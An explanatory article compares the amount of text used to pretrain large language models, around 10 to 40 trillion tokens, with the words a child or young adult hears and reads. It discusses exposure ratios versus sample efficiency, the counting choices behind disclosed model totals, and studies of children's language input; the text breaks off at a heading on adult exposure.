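# Language model training data compared with human lifetime language exposure

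## What is being compared, and why?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training it on a very large body of writing, which for the strongest current models exceeds ten trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, and can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Meta's Llama 3, one of the models whose total is public, was trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens, according to Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Bigger is not always better*. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a 20-year-old has heard or read between about 30 million and 400 million words. The low figure is for someone who grew up around little speech and does not read, and the high one is for a keen reader from a talkative home. Tokens and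 words are not quite the same unit, but if we count them as equal, Llama 3 was trained on roughly 40,000 to 500,000 times as much language as a young adult has heard or read.

The exposure ratio is the amount of language used to train a model divided by the amount a person has encountered. Researchers usually give it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. The ratio compares only inputs. It doesn't measure whether people are also better learners, or by how much, though even specialists sometimes treat it as if it did.

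### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token more likely. A large model has billions of parameters. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

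Developers with a fixed computing budget have to divide it between a bigger model and more training text. The studies that Wilcox and colleagues review found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as much text. That finding is one reason training corpora have become so large.

Repeated text can still be useful for training, so a developer who is short of text can run several full passes through a corpus, called epochs. After ten epochs on 100 million words, the model has processed a billion words, but only 100 million words of distinct text. Human totals contain a different kind of repetition because they count running words, meaning every occurrence of every word. "The dog chased the other dog" has six running words but only four different ones.

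### Where the comparison came from

The comparison predates ChatGPT. *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) proposed reverse-engineering the infant by building systems that take in what a baby takes in and acquire language as a baby does. Speech recognizers at the time worked well but were poor models of a child, partly because they needed so much data. One of them, Deep Speech 2, was trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech plus a few billion words of text. The speech also came with written transcripts, which no infant gets. By age four, a child has heard between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech addressed to them, or 8 to 44 million words, depending on the community. Deep Speech 2 had about 14 times as much speech and 240 times as many words as a Mayan child at the bottom of that range.

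Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticized leaderboards for ranking language models by accuracy while ignoring how much text each was trained on. The model T5 had just scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which untrained human annotators scored 89.8%. T5 beat BERT, a model from the year before, by more than 20 points, but the two had similar designs and differed mainly in scale. BERT's training corpus held 3.3 billion words and T5's about 130 billion, while Linzen estimated that a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. A model that did almost as well as T5 after training on a few dozen million words would still have ranked below it. Linzen wanted leaderboards with fixed training corpora, some of them smaller than 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train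 models on such amounts, has since put much of that into practice.

By 2022 the usual estimate was that language models were trained on a thousand times as many words as a person encounters. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, compared a ten-year-old's 100 million words with the 200 billion used to train GPT-3 (2020). They also expressed corpus sizes in years of human exposure, giving about 300 years for the smallest corpus they considered and 20,000 for GPT-3's. Such conversions are vivid but inconsistent, since the first implies about 3 million words a year and the second 10 million. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a baby would have to listen to 200 million words a day until the age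 of 13 to match a typical corpus of a trillion words. The same article describes a trillion words as a thousand times what a 13-year-old has encountered, but it is ten thousand times the competition's 100 million words.

Frank then gave the most quoted version of the comparison, that language models receive "four or five orders of magnitude more" language than children. The article itself gives a wider range, from at least three orders of magnitude for the most literate adults to up to five for children. Both ends follow from Frank's estimates. GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens are a little over 1,000 times the 400 million words of a heavy reader aged 20. The trillion tokens used to train the model Chinchilla are about 170,000 times the words heard by a five-year-old who has heard only 6 million.

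Nearly all the growth in these ratios has come from larger training sets. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the most recent ratio, "close to a million fold". It compares about 200 million tokens for a person by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. The ratio reaches a million only if the model is trained on 200 trillion tokens, and is 50,000 at ten trillion.

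### Who wants to know

Researchers have long disagreed about whether children need inborn help to learn grammar. Nativists argue that the speech children hear fits many possible grammars, so something inborn must steer them to the right one. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers can test it with a language model that has no built-in grammar, in ways that nobody could with children. They can restrict the model to the input a child gets, or even remove the sentences that seem crucial for learning a grammatical rule, and see whether it learns the rule anyway.

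Warstadt and Bowman worked out when the result of such an experiment carries over to people. A success carries over if the model had no advantage that a child lacks. A failure carries over only if the model had every advantage that a child has, and no one can yet give a model a body, a family and eighteen years of conversation. Successes are therefore the results worth having, and an outsized corpus spoils them. A model that has read thousands of times more sentences than a child may well have met the decisive examples. It may even have met them with commentary, since, as Wilcox and colleagues point out, corpora scraped from the internet probably include linguistics textbooks. (Even a clean success has limits. It shows that a rule is learnable from the input, and children might still be born with it.)

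AI researchers mostly make the comparison because they worry about running out of training text. Gu observed in *More learning, less data* that training a model takes trillions of tokens, orders of magnitude more than a person needs, while new sources of text are running out. Frank ends by raising the same risk. If people become competent on a few hundred million words, then some way of learning from that little exists, at least in brains, and a developer who found an equivalent would have much less need for additional text. Linzen had in mind a more immediate benefit for the many languages with little written text. Tsimane adults in Bolivia speak to their children very little, yet the children still learn the language. If models could learn as these children do, far fewer languages would have too little data.

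Developers may not need such a method. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay presents the numbers as alarming but grants that developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient", because they train a model once and then spread the cost over billions of sessions.

### Exposure and sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give the idea a simple form. They treat performance as a function of the amount of data, one that always rises but sooner or later flattens, and they count a learner as more efficient if it gets to the same height with less. Read the curve the other way round and it yields $n(p)$, the smallest amount of data with which a learner reaches performance $p$. The comparison between a model and a person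 is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{model}}(p)}{n_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

with the same task and the same $p$ above and below the line. A value of 100 means that the model needs a hundred times as much data as the person to do equally well.

The exposure ratio has different quantities in it. It divides $D_{\text{model}}$, everything the model went through, by $D_{\text{human}}$, everything the person met, whether or not either of them needed it. When both learners have reached $p$, the two ratios stand in this relation:

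$$\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{human}}} = \frac{n_{\text{model}}(p)}{n_{\text{human}}(p)} \times \frac{D_{\text{model}}/n_{\text{model}}(p)}{D_{\text{human}}/n_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

The last fraction compares how much each had to spare. If both learners end exactly at $p$ and neither had any data left over, it equals one and the exposure ratio is the efficiency ratio. (It also equals one if both happened to have the same proportion to spare, which would be luck.)

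The amount of language a learner has received can differ greatly from the amount it needs to pass a given test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a child has met 50 million words and a model 5 trillion, and both are tested on grammar and on learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. The child passes both tests, and would have passed either after 25 million words. The model passes the grammar test, and would have passed it after 5 billion words, but it fails the game test even after all 5 trillion.

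| | Child | Model | Model ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met in all | 50 million | 5 trillion | 100,000 |
| Words needed to pass the grammar test | 25 million | 5 billion | 200 |
| Words needed to pass the game test | 25 million | more than 5 trillion | more than 200,000 |

The exposure ratio is 100,000 for both grammar and the game. The model's disadvantage is a factor of 200 in grammar and at least 200,000 on the game, so the exposure ratio is a poor measure of it.

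Both children and language models can learn from less data than they often receive. Some children hear more than ten times as much speech as others. Dupoux remarks that if they needed all of it, some would begin to babble at six months and others at five years, but the observed range is six to ten months. Models don't need most of a frontier corpus to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best entries in the first BabyLM Challenge came within a few percentage points of people on tests of this one skill after training on no more than 100 million words.

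It also follows that there may be no single efficiency ratio. Tucker and colleagues describe one case in which there would be, where the better learner performs exactly as if it had a constant multiple of the other's data, but people and models may not be related in that way. Because the curves flatten, the last few points of performance can require most of the data, so comparing two learners at slightly different performance levels can change the estimated ratio a great deal.

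Matching the levels is hard in any case, because a model and a person do not learn the same things. Llama 3's corpus covers dozens of languages, and 17% of it is computer code. The code alone comes to some 2.5 trillion tokens, over 6,000 times everything that Frank's heavy reader has heard and read. The model has also trained on medicine, case law and the rest of what people put online, so it has covered more ground than any single person could. A large part of the exposure ratio may be due to that breadth. No human being has learned all of this material, so nobody knows how many words a person would need to do so.

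People learn things that no amount of text has taught a language model. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of a teenager who can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this count leaves out almost two decades of seeing and moving, and that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", meaning what a learner brings to the task. In a reply, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the point about driving hours, but added that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours even after eighteen years of varied experience.

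Writers often treat the ratio of data received as a ratio of sample efficiency, although the two can differ for many reasons. In the abstract, Frank gives the difference in data received and then asks what explains "this vast difference in sample efficiency". Later in the article, Frank acknowledges that much of the apparent gap could come from testing models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple, well-supported tasks. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes people as thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than models, but does not specify a common level of performance at which to compare them. Frank's better argument is that adults pass most of the tests developers use to evaluate models, after receiving a small fraction of the text that models do. This makes a real difference in efficiency likely for at least some abilities, but does not show how large it is.

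Three questions remain. How big is the gap when both sides are counted carefully and in the same unit? Does it come from the models' methods, their size, their lack of what children see and the people around them, or something that evolution already gave children? And what does the gap mean for AI, especially for developers who expect to run out of text?

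## How much text are frontier models trained on?

Developers who disclose the size of their pretraining runs now report about 12 to 40 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish totals for their main models, so figures for those models are outside estimates.

### Disclosed totals

The best-known older figure is for GPT-3, and it has two versions because OpenAI assembled about 500 billion tokens in 2020 but trained the model on only 300 billion. Using the smaller figure lowers the ratio of GPT-3's training data to the language exposure of Frank's heavy reader from 1,250 to 750. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which some comparisons round down to a trillion.

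Most of the figures for 2024 and 2025 in the table below come from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that quotes developers' statements. The others come from technical reports: *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (a university institute in Abu Dhabi, 2026), and *Motif 3* (a Korean company, 2026).

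| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 0.3 | OpenAI's paper |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 | DeepMind's paper |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | about 40 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
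| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 2026 | 17 | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 | Microsoft AI |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 2026 | 20 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
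| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |
| K2-Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | 2026 | 15.1 (largest model); 22 (four smaller ones) | *K2-Horizon* |

The number of training tokens rose about fiftyfold in the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. Since then, the range across models has widened more than the counts have risen. The 2026 figures range from 12.5 trillion to 33 trillion, all below the 40 trillion that Meta gave for Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

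Some developers release models for anyone to download without saying how much text they were trained on. The tracker lists the training totals for xAI's Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 as undisclosed. Google gives totals for its open Gemma models (14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3) but not for Gemini.

Even a published total can be hard to interpret. The Decoder points out that DeepSeek names none of the datasets behind its 33 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's page for the same model lists the amount of training text only as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", which would fit every model in the table since 2024. The K2-Horizon team, however, released 21.6 terabytes of training data, so outsiders can count the tokens themselves.

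### Estimates for closed models

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train closed models. It estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for GPT-4, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and $5 \times 10^{25}$ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, based partly on its benchmark scores. Epoch labels both estimates low-precision.

A standard approximation connects computing to text:

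$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of tokens it processes in training. When a developer discloses $N$ and $D$, anyone can calculate $C$. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. Calculating $D$ from $C$ requires $N$, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate of $C$ implies 35 trillion tokens if GPT-4 used 100 billion parameters per token, but only 7 trillion if it used 500 billion.

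Direct estimates of closed models' token counts have weaker support. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives no basis for its range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* starts from OpenAI's known data partnerships and estimates about 500 trillion tokens of raw material, with more than 70 trillion left after cleaning. But a partnership doesn't show how much of the partner's data OpenAI used for GPT-5, if any.

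The disclosed totals are probably a better guide. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro, after 33 trillion tokens, was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. That makes it unlikely that a model needed hundreds of trillions of tokens to reach the frontier at that time. It doesn't rule out that the leading companies used several times as much as DeepSeek, since a company that is catching up can save on data by training on the leader's outputs. (The Decoder found nothing in DeepSeek's report to confirm the common suspicion that it did this.)

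### What the totals include

**Repeated text.** Our World in Data (2026) defines the size of a training dataset as the number of distinct data points, however often they are repeated in training. Developers more often report the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens, but only about 4 trillion were distinct because it went through the data one and a half times. Alibaba describes a Qwen3 dataset "with a total of 36 trillion tokens", which could be either count.

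Tokens processed are the better match for the human figures, which count running words and so include repeats too.

Some very large figures count raw text, which is filtered before any model trains on it. The GPT-5 estimate is about seven times larger for the raw text than for the cleaned dataset. Microsoft's cleaning, for example, removes menus and page footers, exact copies, documents that are at least 80% similar to another, and pages generated from a website's template. An exposure ratio should count only the text that remains after such filtering.

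**Synthetic data.** Models now generate a good deal of the text that other models train on. Arcee used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, according to VentureBeat, which would be nearly half of the model's 17 trillion training tokens. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion. Microsoft used none, and also tried to remove AI-generated pages from the text it collected.

Synthetic tokens count as exposure because the model learns from them as it does from any other text. But a total that includes them can overstate or understate how much human writing the model draws on, directly or indirectly. For an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used five prompts to rewrite existing web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens, so some of that model's 25 trillion training tokens repeat the same content in other words. NVIDIA did the rewriting with a model from Alibaba's Qwen3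 family, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's total excludes those tokens, though some of what Qwen3 learned from them may have ended up in the rewritten pages.

Models that accept images convert them into tokens too, and developers often report a single total for text and images. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The tracker adds the two runs together and lists 30.5 trillion, which overstates the amount of text. The excess may be small, since the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) recommends introducing images early and in a low proportion. Meta's total of 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout also includes images.

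**The tokenizer.** Each model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, and tokenizers differ. Motif's can treat several words in a row as one token. Its developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they tested. (How many words a token is worth is a separate problem.)

Many developers follow pretraining with a shorter stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but from more carefully chosen documents. Microsoft lists 3.55 trillion mid-training tokens separately from its 30 trillion pretraining tokens. NVIDIA's total of 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes a final 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, so it is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 30 trillion.

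In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Pretraining totals leave out the text the model writes during these attempts, which can be considerable. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. As a hypothetical example, 100,000 tasks with 1,000 attempts each and 10,000 tokens per attempt would produce a trillion tokens.

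It makes sense to leave these tokens out of an exposure ratio, because the human totals cover only what people hear and read, not what they say, write or work out on paper. But the attempts matter for sample efficiency, because a comparison of how quickly people and models learn a skill has to include practice.

### One model, five totals

Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 shows how much these choices matter. It gives the number of distinct tokens available from each kind of source and the number the model processed in pretraining.

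| Source | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Tokens processed (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| All sources | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

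Training went through the mathematics more than five times on average and left out most of the multilingual text. The bottom row therefore does not represent a single pass through the whole corpus, although it looks like one.

The table also implies that Microsoft trained the model on at most 16.9 trillion distinct tokens. Training went through code, science, mathematics and books more than once each on average, so these sources contributed at most the 10.5 trillion distinct tokens available. The other sources contributed at most the 6.4 trillion tokens processed in training. The true total may be lower, because each row combines several datasets and Microsoft repeated some of them more than others, up to eight times.

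| What is counted | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Everything processed in pretraining and mid-training | 33.6 |
| Everything processed in pretraining | 30.0 |
| Distinct tokens available | 29.2 |
| Distinct tokens seen in pretraining | at most 16.9 |
| Distinct tokens seen in pretraining, without code | at most 9.5 |

One model's training data can therefore be counted as 33.6 trillion tokens or as fewer than 10 trillion, a difference of more than a factor of three. That difference is large when comparing two models, but it matters less when comparing models with people, because Frank's estimates of a 20-year-old's language exposure already differ by a factor of 13.

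The most suitable count for that comparison is the number of tokens a model processes in pretraining, after filtering and including repeats and synthetic text. By that measure, a reasonable range for recent frontier models is 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, and a reasonable single figure for 2026 is 30 trillion. The largest closed models may have been trained on more than 40 trillion, but no developer in the table has reported this.

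## How many words does a child hear?

A child in an average American home hears close to 7 million words a year and about 20 million by the age of three, according to estimates by Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Nobody counted those words one by one. Like everyone else who gives such a figure, Frank took the number of words per hour in a sample of recordings and multiplied:

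$$W = r \times h \times 365$$

Here $W$ is the number of words a child hears in a year, $r$ the number per waking hour and $h$ the number of hours awake each day. Frank estimated $r$ from transcripts from the homes of 42 children, where adults spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour to the child. With $h$ set at 12, that gives 6.7 million words a year, or 561,000 a month.

The annual estimate depends heavily on $h$. Dupoux assumed that young children are awake for nine hours a day, which would give 5.0 million words a year from the same transcripts. The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who published the best-known counts in 1995, assumed 14 hours, which would give 7.9 million. Small babies sleep far more than three-year-olds, so any constant figure is wrong for part of early childhood, and 12 hours probably overstates waking time in the first year. The number of words heard per hour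 seems to vary less with age. Frank checked four other sets of recordings and found no clear trend between 8 and 36 months.

### Ways of counting

Hart and Risley sent an observer into 42 Kansas homes for an hour a month until the child was three, and transcribed the talk. This came to about 30 hours per family. Dupoux's figures for these families give about 2,150 words an hour addressed to the child in the 13 best-off homes and about 615 in the six homes on welfare.

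Children tend to hear more speech in an observed hour than in an ordinary one, because the parents know that someone is listening and the visit takes place when the child is awake and has an adult to talk to. Researchers who recorded 44 infants both in hour-long videos and in recordings that ran all day found two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos. Multiplying the rate from an observed hour by all of a child's waking hours will therefore overestimate the total.

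Dupoux's table includes another American study, in which an observer visited for an hour a month. For the most talkative of the study's six English-speaking families, the table gives 2,858 hours of speech a year. At nine hours a day, a child is awake for only 3,285 hours a year, so somebody would have to be talking for 87% of that time. This family may have been that talkative, but it seems more likely that the observer visited at its busiest times or that Dupoux's conversion from utterances to hours gave too high a figure.

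If the child wears a recorder, no visitor has to be present. The most widely used system, LENA, consists of a small recorder in the pocket of a child's vest and software that estimates how many words adults spoke nearby. Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues used it with 329 children aged 2 to 48 months in *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis* (2017). The families recorded one day a month for 6 to 38 months, producing 3,213 recordings of 12 hours each.

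According to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year of life?*, LENA's count covers adult speech within about ten feet of the child, whoever the adult is talking to. The count leaves out everything other children say. In the developer's own tests, on 70 hours of recordings, the software and human transcribers agreed 82% of the time in identifying adult words. That is decent agreement about who is speaking, but it doesn't measure how far off a day's word count might be.

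The number of adult words children hear varies enormously between families. In 321 day-long recordings of children aged two to four, it ranged from 3,177 to 45,478 a day, with a mean of about 18,000. That mean is equivalent to 6.6 million words a year, almost the same as Frank's 6.7 million. The match is reassuring because the two methods have little in common, although only one count includes overheard speech.

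Even a full-day recording is only a sample of what a child hears. A Saturday with two parents at home may sound very different from a Tuesday at nursery, and a family that knows it is being recorded may talk more than usual. Some recordings also stop early. In *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, an Australian study, two families switched the recorder off before the child's bedtime. The study filled in the missing hours at the average rate for the rest of the day.

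The fullest counts come from recording a home almost continuously. Deb Roy pioneered this method in the Speechome project, which followed one child. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, extended it to 15 American families, recording 12 to 14 hours a day during the child's first 1,000 days. They have analysed eight of the children so far, and the automatic transcripts contain between 6 and 27 million words per child. No family recorded for more than 990 days, so the child with 27 million words heard an average of at least 830,000 a month. These totals are incomplete because cameras and microphones in the main rooms miss what the child hears in the car, at the park or at a relative's house.

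Few families will accept cameras at home for three years, so other researchers pool shorter recordings from many homes. Bergelson and colleagues (2019) combined day-long recordings from 61 homes in four North American cities and had people label 10,861 utterances to separate speech to the child from speech between adults. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) gathered more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children on six continents, or about 40 hours per child. That was too much to transcribe by hand, so they used automatic measures. This is the largest sample, but it adds little to the count of words heard because the study mainly measured how much the children vocalized.

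### Speech to the child and speech around the child

A child also overhears adults talking to each other, siblings arguing and neighbours at the door. Dupoux's estimates, from four studies, show how much this overheard speech can add to child-directed speech.

| Homes | Addressed to the child (million words a year) | All speech (million words a year) | Lowest and highest family, all speech |
|---|---|---|---|
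| English-speaking, US, well-off (13 families, Hart and Risley) | 7.1 | 11.0 | 5.2–17.9 |
| English-speaking, US, well-off (6 families, another study) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 11.2–25.7 |
| Dutch, well-off (1 family) | 1.4 | 9.3 | – |
| English-speaking, US, low-income (6 families, Hart and Risley) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.2–5.0 |
| Spanish-speaking, US, low-income (29 families) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.5–9.4 |
| Mayan, rural (6 families) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.3–5.8 |

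Some of these totals are less certain than they look. For Hart and Risley's families, Dupoux had figures only for speech addressed to the child, and estimated the total by assuming that such speech made up 62% to 64% of everything the child heard. The share was 46% in the Mayan homes and 15% in the Dutch home. Dupoux recommends taking all the conversions "with a large grain of salt".

The assumed share of speech addressed to the child may well be too high. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* compared several communities and found that in all of them children heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. If that was also true in Kansas, the best-off children there heard more than 14 million words a year, not 11 million. The paper also found that men and other children did less of the talking to young children in North America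 than elsewhere. Because LENA counts only adult words, it probably misses more speech in places where siblings and cousins look after small children.

How researchers count overheard speech matters most where adults seldom talk to young children. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia spend less than one minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four. At Dupoux's rate of 400 milliseconds per word, a minute holds 150 words, so a child awake for 12 hours a day would hear fewer than 700,000 words a year of one-on-one speech. The total a child hears is much harder to estimate. In day-long recordings of 24 children from the region, the estimate of all input quadruples if researchers include overlapping voices, background voices and sounds that are not words, instead of counting only speech that is near and clear.

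Children can learn from both kinds of speech, though they seem to get more from speech addressed to them. For an exposure ratio the broader count is the fairer one, because a model's total also includes text from which it learned little. (Voices too faint or jumbled to make out are another matter, since nobody could learn words from them.)

### The 30-million-word gap

Hart and Risley famously estimated that by the age of four, children of professional parents had heard some 30 million more words than children in families on welfare. Like every other total, theirs is an hourly rate multiplied by waking hours. *How much should you talk to your toddler?*, which reviews the dispute, points out that they assumed 100 waking hours a week. At 2,150 words an hour, a professional family's child would hear 11.2 million words a year, and at 615 words an hour a child in a family on welfare would hear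 3.2 million. Over four years the difference is 32 million.

With Dupoux's nine-hour day, the gap calculated from the same recordings shrinks by more than a third, to 20 million words.

Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. Only six families were on welfare. The observers came for one hour a month, and their presence may have affected some parents more than others. They also stopped when the children were three, so the figure for the fourth year is a straight-line projection.

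Later attempts to find the gap have had mixed results. Douglas Sperry, Linda Sperry and Peggy Miller (2019) examined transcripts from five American communities and did not find the difference that Hart and Risley had reported. They found that families within each social class varied a great deal, and concluded that counts that leave out bystanders and additional caregivers miss more of what poorer children hear than of what richer children hear. Critics replied that the study had no group comparable to Hart and Risley's professional families, and that overheard speech is a poor substitute for being spoken to.

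In a much larger sample, Gilkerson and colleagues also found that children in lower-status families heard fewer adult words a day, but the difference came to only about 4 million words by age four. The Australian researchers found a gap by 18 months between the children of more and less educated parents.

Average word exposure probably does differ between social groups, but by several times less than 30 million words. The absolute gap hardly matters for the comparison with models, since 30 million words is one millionth of a 30-trillion-token corpus. The ratio between the groups matters more. By Hart and Risley's figures, a child of professionals hears 3.5 times as many words as a child from a family on welfare, so the ratio of a model's training data to a child's exposure is 3.5 times higher for the child from the family on welfare.

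### From monthly rates to a childhood total

Frank's 2023 bounds, which most comparisons with language models now use, start from two monthly rates. The high one is about a million words a month, based on Dupoux's table and on Roy's recordings. The low one, for children who grow up around little speech, is about 100,000 and comes from Bergelson's 61 homes. Five years is 60 months, so:

$$10^6 \times 60 = 6 \times 10^7 \qquad\qquad 10^5 \times 60 = 6 \times 10^6$$

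A five-year-old has therefore heard between 6 million and 60 million words. If a child is awake 12 hours a day, the two rates are about 270 and 2,700 words an hour.

Frank called the upper bound soft, and the newer data support this. In the 42 homes behind the 2026 estimate, a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as many words as the average, or 960,000 a month. If rates vary between families in the way Frank assumes, about one child in seven would exceed a million. The lower bound is more than three standard deviations below the average, so few homes in such a sample would come near it. But the quietest Spanish-speaking family in Dupoux's table falls below it, at about 40,000 words a month.

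Frank's average rate gives 34 million words by age five, which is a better single figure than either bound. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) uses a rounder range of 10 to 100 million for early development. It also reports that CHILDES, the standard archive of transcribed conversations with children, holds only about 29 million words of English, about as many as a child in an average home would hear in a little over four years.

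*AI Learning Efficiency*, a web essay critical of large language models, estimates a ceiling by assuming that a child hears constant talk. At 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, the total after four years is 105 million words. The essay calls this "ludicrously high" and supposes that the real total is 10 to 100 times smaller. On Frank's figures, an average child hears about a quarter of the ceiling by that age. The essay's guess of 1 to 10 million words is therefore too low, and would fit only a fairly quiet home.

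The BabyLM Challenge's limit of 100 million words comes from a similar calculation. Its organizers took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from Gilkerson's recordings and multiplied it by 12 years, up to the start of adolescence, to get 24 to 84 million, which they rounded up. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also describes 100 million words as "about the input of an adolescent", but it estimates that a child learning English hears about 10 million words a year, which would add up to 100 million by age ten.

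By age 13, a child would have heard 87 million words at Frank's average rate, or between 16 million and 156 million using the 2023 bounds. "Under 100 million" is therefore about right for an average child but too low for one in a very talkative home. All these totals assume that the rate measured in babies and toddlers stays the same through a decade of school, friends and television. The oldest children in Gilkerson's study were four, and the recordings Frank used to check for a trend only covered children up to age three. The figure for a 13-year-old is therefore much less certain than the one for a three-year-old, even before counting anything the child reads.

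### What children can do by then

The table sets Frank's three rates beside what children can typically do at each age.

| Age | Words heard, low rate (millions) | Words heard, average rate (millions) | Words heard, high rate (millions) | Typical abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 12 | Understands some common words and begins to speak |
| 2 | 2.4 | 13 | 24 | Puts words together |
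| 3 | 3.6 | 20 | 36 | Uses hundreds of different words, in short sentences |
| 5 | 6 | 34 | 60 | Speaks in mostly grammatical sentences and can learn a new board game from an explanation |

In an average home, a child has heard about 10 million words by 18 months, when they speak in single words, and about 30 million by four and a half, when their sentences are mostly grammatical. As with babbling, the age at which children first combine words varies much less than the amount of speech they hear, so a child in a quiet home may be combining words after hearing 2 or 3 million. The averages therefore don't show how many words a child needs.

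Hearing more speech seems to help children learn language. In *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*, Coffey and Snedeker combined 71 studies with 4,760 participants and found that children whose caregivers talk to them more tend to have better language skills. The studies differ widely in design, and the correlation can't show how much of the difference the talking caused. Talkative parents may also pass on an aptitude for language, and children who talk a lot get more replies from their caregivers.

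Age also affects how much a child learns from each time they hear a word. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to repeated checklists from 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found that the number of times a child has to hear a word before saying it falls steeply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Children also differ in how early they learn words. Among the eight children Raviv studied, the age at which a child had learned half the words on a standard checklist ranged from 12 to 22 months.

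## How many words has an adult heard and read?

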